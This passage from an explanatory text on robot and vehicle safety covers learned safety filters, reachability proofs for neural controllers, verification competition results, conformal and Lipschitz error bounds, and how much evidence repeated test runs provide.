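In a harder test, each trial began with a push to the robot. FAITH kept the robot out of the zones in 85.45% of trials, compared with 84.52% for the best barrier filter and 21.53% without a filter. The robot learned to respond to a strong push by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected zone. In the trials where every method failed, the robot entered the zone about 40% less deeply with FAITH than without a filter.

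The same policies ran on a real Unitree G1 robot, which recovered from a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong one. The researchers collected no failure statistics from these demonstrations. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

### The cost of intervening too often

A filter that rejects every command is safe but useless, and even a well-designed filter can interfere with a good plan. In the running example, steady braking at 4 m/s² stops the car exactly at the line. With b = 5 and α = 1, the barrier condition allows this plan until the car is 8 m from the line, then requires harder braking because the margin is shrinking too fast. The extra braking jolts the passengers without improving safety.

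Mootz and colleagues studied a deeper cause of needless refusals, which is that the filter can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. Suppose a world model's latent state records the stopping car's distance but not its speed. Two cars at 30 m, one doing 10 m/s and the other 20 m/s, then have the same latent state. If the filter stops the fast car from continuing, it has to stop the slow one too.

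To measure this, the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe examples that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous example. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe examples to catch every recorded dangerous one.

One experiment compared three filter designs in the same simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal past a block visible only in the camera images. The first filter used the world model's ordinary latent state. For the second, the world model was also trained to predict danger. The third had its own image encoder, trained only on examples labelled safe or dangerous. Each threshold was set so that the filter should accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

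| | Ordinary latent state | World model also trained on danger | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Dangers caused by the block that the filter accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Reachable goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced collisions to about 7% of runs, and the planner still reached 72% of the reachable goals. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions, mostly by stopping the ball. More than 60% of their runs with a reachable goal ended with the ball neither at the goal nor in a collision.

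The third row shows how an average can hide a serious weakness. The first filter met its overall target of 2%, yet it accepted 15% of the dangers caused by the block, because its latent state barely represented the block. A test of this explanation used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, while the third distinguished 86%.

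Training the controller with the filter in place can also reduce the performance lost to corrections. Zhang and colleagues trained their task policy this way so that it could find routes that needed little correction. In a simulated driving task, the policy earned an average reward of 19.2, compared with 9.0 when it had learned without the filter. Human drivers are harder to retrain, so *Safety with Agency* (2025), on driver assistance in motorsport, presents a filter that changes the driver's actions as little as possible without modelling the driver's intentions.

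Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds for the 2% target in the maze using random actions, so the guarantee holds only for dangers like those that arise from random actions. A planner instead selects its actions, and the tests of long searches showed that it may select ones that a learned model misjudges. Extending the guarantee to actions a planner proposes remains future work.

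## What can be proved or tested before deployment

Before deploying a controller, engineers can try to prove that it is safe, or run it many times and count the failures. The two methods support different kinds of claims and depend on different assumptions.

### What a safety proof covers

A safety proof covers a stated set of starting states, a model of the dynamics with a limit on its error, and a fixed span of time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define this formally for a machine that a neural network controls. If x is the state and u(x) the network's command, the next state is

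x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F describes how the machine moves by itself, B how the command affects it, δ the length of a time step and ε an unknown disturbance within stated bounds. The system is safe if, from every starting state and under every allowed disturbance, it avoids the unsafe states at each of T steps and reaches its goal at one of them.

An engineer might prove that the stopping car stays short of the line for 6 s if it starts 49 to 51 m away at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s and its brakes deliver 90 to 100% of each request. The proof would not apply to a car that starts at 21 m/s, to brakes that deliver 80%, or to any time after the first 6 s.

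### Which questions an algorithm can always answer

A program can exhaustively check a system with finitely many states. It lists the starting states, adds every state the system can reach from those in one step, and repeats until there are no new states to add. With a million states, it finishes after at most a million rounds, and its answer is exact.

A list of the states a thermostat can reach may never end, because the temperature varies continuously. Computer scientists model such a system as a hybrid automaton, which combines a finite set of modes with continuous variables. The reachability question is whether the system can ever get from its starting states to a given set of states, such as the unsafe ones. The question is decidable for a class of systems if some algorithm stops with the correct answer for every system in the class.

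Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, located the boundary precisely for rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate between two fixed limits in each mode. Their example is a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 cm/s or rises at 1 to 3 cm/s, depending on a valve. Reachability is decidable under two restrictions:

- The system never compares two variables that have different rate limits.
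- Whenever a variable's rate limits change, the variable restarts from a newly assigned value.

Under these restrictions, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm's memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the system's description, but its running time may grow exponentially. The algorithm replaces each variable with two others that track its lowest and highest possible values. For example, a water level that starts at 100 cm and falls at 2 to 4 cm per second is between 100 − 4t and 100 − 2t cm after t seconds. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* explains more generally that some classes of hybrid automata have uncountably many states but can still be analyzed with methods designed for finite systems.

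Relaxing either restriction makes reachability undecidable, even for a system whose only continuous variables are ordinary clocks and one stopwatch (a clock that can pause). Henzinger and colleagues prove this by showing that such systems can simulate a simple kind of computer for which no algorithm can always predict whether a program will halt.

The water tank breaks the second restriction because its level doesn't jump to a new value when the valve turns, and the thermostat breaks it too. The stopping car is also outside the decidable class, since its distance shrinks at a rate that depends on its speed. No single program can answer the question for every system in an undecidable class, but many individual systems are still easy to verify. The thermostat in the earlier example, for instance, clearly keeps the room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C.

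Practical tools therefore don't guarantee an answer. They calculate a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach within a fixed time span. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that time. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include states that the system can't reach.

### Reachability analysis of a neural controller

Suppose a network with a single neuron controls the stopping car and requests a deceleration of

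u = max(0, 1.4v − 0.48d).

At 20 m/s and 50 m from the line, it requests 4 m/s². The analysis then works as follows.

1. Enclose the states. The distance is between 49 and 51 m and the speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s.
2. Bound the network's output. The weakest request comes from the lowest speed and greatest distance, 1.4 × 19.5 − 0.48 × 51 ≈ 2.8 m/s². The strongest is about 5.2 m/s².
3. Propagate the ranges through the dynamics. After 0.1 s, the speed is between 19.5 − 0.52 = 18.98 and 20.5 − 0.28 = 20.22 m/s, and the distance between 46.96 and 49.08 m.
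4. Check the new ranges for unsafe states and repeat from step 2 until the time span ends.

For a larger network, the tool bounds the output layer by layer. A neuron that computes max(0, z) is easy to bound if z is always positive or always negative. If z can lie between −1 and 3, the function bends within that range, and the tool encloses it between straight lines. The upper line is 3(z + 1)/4, which allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. These overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

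#### Why the enclosures grow

In the example, the calculated speed range widens from 1 m/s to 1.24 m/s in one step, although the true range shrinks to 0.96 m/s. The calculation combines the lowest speed with the strongest braking, but this controller brakes hardest when the speed is high. After five steps, the calculated range is 2.6 m/s wide, while the true range is 0.8 m/s wide.

A tool can avoid this error by tracking how the quantities depend on one another. Substituting the controller's formula into the dynamics gives v′ = 0.86v + 0.048d, and the exact range follows from this equation. For large networks, tools do something similar using approximate linear formulas, which takes more computation.

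The shape of the enclosure causes another error, known as wrapping. If a tool stores every region as an upright box and the motion turns a square region by 45°, the new box must be √2 times as wide to contain the corners. After eight such turns, the true region is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes reduces these errors, since each box starts out narrow. But each additional quantity split multiplies the number of boxes. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, can also split the states at later steps. In two tests with the same number of pieces, this made the volume of the final region 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

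### The cruise control benchmark

Developers of these tools compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for neural controllers. One of the 12 benchmarks is an adaptive cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons that sets the car's acceleration ten times a second.

The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, with another car 79 to 100 m ahead doing 32 to 32.2 m/s. The car in front then begins to slow down, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². The tools must prove that for 5 s the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s, about 52 m in total at the starting speed. All four did:

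| Tool | Time to prove the cruise controller safe |
|---|---|
| CORA | 3.18 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.92 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.49 s |
| immrax | 0.12 s |

The fastest tool, immrax, analyzes a slightly different system because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously. This assumption can change the safety result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the controller safe, while immrax found that it fails with continuous updates.

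The cruise control benchmark is also easy to pass. A controller that always commanded zero acceleration would pass, because the gap would be about 68 m after 5 s, but it would break the distance rule less than 2 s later. The proofs rule out dangerous acceleration by the network during those 5 s, but they provide no evidence about emergency braking.

The tools reach their limits on harder benchmarks. For a drone with 12 state variables, CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool could verify a spacecraft docking controller, although its simulated runs looked stable. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states for this benchmark grew too large to be useful.

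None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, far fewer than the driving networks described earlier. But the way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 s to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 s to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a nonlinear cruise control benchmark. The best tool solved all 50 problems, with 34 proofs of safety and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. If all three worked on the same 50 problems, their answers must conflict on at least one, since 34 and 17 add up to 51.

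### Extending proofs to learned dynamics

The same reasoning works with a learned model if engineers can bound its error. They treat the error as a disturbance and compute a set containing every state it could produce. But the bound has to hold for states and commands missing from the data, too. Schoellig and colleagues list which guarantees each kind of learning can support. A Gaussian process, for example, can support a guarantee that the system will stay within its limits with a stated probability. Model-free reinforcement learning provides no guarantee by itself.

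#### Trusted regions from Lipschitz constants

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the error by limiting how fast it can change between data points. Let f be the true dynamics, g the learned model and L the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. If no point in a region is further than b from a training point, and the error at the training points is at most e, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

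ε = L·b + e.

In their one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, which gives ε ≈ 0.19.

The true L is unknown, so the researchers estimate it from batches of random pairs of points. They calculate how steeply the error changes between the two points of each pair and record the largest value in each batch. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these maxima and use it to choose an estimate that should exceed the true L with probability ρ, which was 0.975 in the experiments.

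The planner keeps the machine in the trusted region and accepts a step only if some correction would return the learned model to the plan in one step. For a plan with states x₀ to x_K, the theorem states that if this correction exists at every step and the estimate of L is high enough, then "under the true dynamics ‖x̃ₖ − xₖ‖ ≤ ε for all k", where x̃ₖ is the state the machine actually reaches. The machine therefore avoids every obstacle that is more than ε from the plan. A second theorem shows that it stays close to the goal after it arrives.

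Both theorems assume that the true dynamics contain no randomness, that the samples used to estimate L are independent, and that the machine has at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm that accepts a speed for each joint meets the last condition, but the stopping car doesn't, because it has one control and two state variables.

All the experiments were simulations:

| System | Guaranteed limit ε | Largest error with the method | Largest error with an ordinary planner |
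|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system, 70 runs | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Drone with six controls, 100 runs | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints, 25 runs | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The drone also followed 500 plans past obstacles without a collision. For the arm, the researchers checked for collisions only at random positions near the plan, so this part of the safety argument was not a complete proof.

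The 97.5% probability depends on how well the Weibull distribution fits, and a statistical test can miss a poor fit. The samples must also cover the whole trusted region. The brake model fitted earlier to gentle braking was accurate until the tyres began to slide, when its error rose steeply. An estimate of L from gentle stops alone would be far too low for an emergency stop, so someone would have to brake hard many times to collect the data.

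#### Conformal guarantees for world models

World models have compressed internal states, which make their prediction errors harder to bound with physics. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which derives a bound from the model's errors on data held back from training.

Suppose engineers record 299 prediction errors and then observe a new one. If all 300 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new error has a 1 in 300 chance of being the largest. The largest recorded error is therefore a limit that holds for one step with probability 299/300. Over a 15-step plan, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once is at most 15/300, or 5%. With fewer than 299 recorded errors, the method can't give a finite limit at this confidence level.

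The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* scales the limit to the state and command, because some predictions are less certain than others. It then calculates a tube around the plan, a set of internal states Rₖˢ and a set of commands Rₖᵘ for each step k. For a plan of T steps and a chosen error probability δ, the theorem guarantees

P[sₖ ∈ Rₖˢ for k = 0, …, T and uₖ ∈ Rₖᵘ for k = 0, …, T − 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

where sₖ is the actual internal state and uₖ the actual command. It has three assumptions:

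- At each step, the prediction error, scaled by its expected size, is exchangeable with the recorded ones.
- The disturbances that the planner allows for include the calibrated range of errors at the states and commands that actually occur.
- The controller keeps the system in the tube under every allowed disturbance.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify, because a planner's search may favour commands whose effects the model predicts wrongly. Nath and colleagues try to limit this by varying the recorded motions and keeping the tube near familiar states, which makes exchangeability more plausible but doesn't prove it.

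The theorem also concerns internal states, so it doesn't by itself establish a limit on collisions. A second learned network classifies internal states as safe or unsafe, and the researchers calibrate its threshold separately. The network's mistakes add to the risk, and so does each new plan the controller makes during a long run.

They tested the method in simulation, with 35 combinations of start and goal per task for their own planner:

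| Task | Runs that stayed safe, with tubes | Runs that stayed safe, same constraints without tubes | Runs both safe and successful, with tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm with a limit on one joint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 94% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 89% |

The tubes greatly improved safety in two of the three tasks. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 s per step, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 7 to 13 m. Two robot arms also moved a real rope, but that test used the ordinary planner without the safety constraints, so it provides no evidence that the guarantee holds on hardware.

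### What a run of successful tests supports

Testing doesn't require a model of the controller, so it works for a network of any size. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 runs, p is about 0.001. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, 3,000 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Engineers describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One failure in those runs raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and two raise it to about 1 in 480. By the same formula, the 35 safe rope runs above show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8%.

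Showing that failures are rare requires a lot of testing. To support a claim of less than one serious failure per 100 million km, a fleet has to drive 300 million km without one. A thousand cars that each cover 200 km a day would need just over four years. Simulation is much faster, but its results may not hold on real hardware. The policy that broke the wheel of a real cart had worked in a simulation without sensor noise.

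#### Changing conditions

The claim applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 runs took place on wet roads. Those 30 runs support only the claim that the failure rate on wet roads is below about 9.5%. If half of all trips in a month were on wet roads, nearly 5% of that month's trips could fail without contradicting the test results.

Similar runs also provide less evidence than varied ones. Repeating a simulation 3,000 times with identical inputs and no randomness provides no more evidence than running it once. If testers make 100 nearly identical runs at each of 30 junctions, the evidence about other junctions is closer to that from 30 varied runs than from 3,000.

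#### Software updates

Retraining can change a network's behaviour even in situations its developers didn't mean to affect. In the block-pushing experiment described earlier, retraining the same network could reverse the direction in which it turned the block. The 3,000 runs therefore apply, strictly speaking, only to the version that made them. If developers release ten versions and test each 300 times, the tests of each version alone support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

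Rerunning old test cases on a new version is a good way to find faults that have returned. But if developers have used those cases to improve the network, its results on them no longer fairly represent its performance elsewhere, so developers need new cases to support a new claim about the failure rate.

#### Runs that can't be repeated

Random variation between runs doesn't invalidate the calculation, as long as the runs are independent and the variation is the same in service, but it does make repairs harder to confirm. If a situation causes a failure 10% of the time, one successful rerun after a repair is weak evidence, because the unrepaired controller would succeed 90% of the time. The chance that an unrepaired controller would succeed every time drops below 5% only after 29 reruns. Chaotic motion causes the same difficulty, even in a controller with no randomness.

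### Proof or large-scale testing

A proof is better than testing at ruling out rare failures that fall within its assumptions. In the earlier example of a car that hit an obstacle from a 1 cm band of starting positions, 100 random tests had a 72% chance of missing the band, whereas a proof would have to cover every position. If the attempt at a proof were inconclusive, engineers would at least know that they had not ruled out a collision.

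Testing is more useful than proof when the proof's assumptions are in doubt. A correct proof about the Roborace car's steering controller would not have covered the invalid value that locked the steering, unless the model had included the CAN bus. A test of the complete car could reveal such a fault, although this one appeared only after a brief spike during an earlier lap.

Current proof methods can't replace testing for large driving networks, because the proofs in the competition covered at most a thousand neurons and less than a minute of motion. Testing alone also gives only weak evidence about very rare failures, especially if the software changes every few weeks. The safety cases that regulators require can use both proofs and tests.

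Engineers can also prove a property of a small safety filter instead of the network. Suppose a filter assumes that the stopping car can decelerate by at least 3.5 m/s², and applies the brakes in time to stop at the line whatever the network requests. A proof of the filter holds whichever network the car uses, so tests can concentrate on the braking assumption. If the brakes deliver at least 3.5 m/s² in 3,000 independent emergency stops, engineers can be 95% confident that they fall short less than once in 1,000 such stops under those conditions. These results remain valid after the network is retrained, but not after the car is fitted with different tyres. The proof also assumes that the car detects the stop line and measures its distance correctly, which engineers have to test separately.
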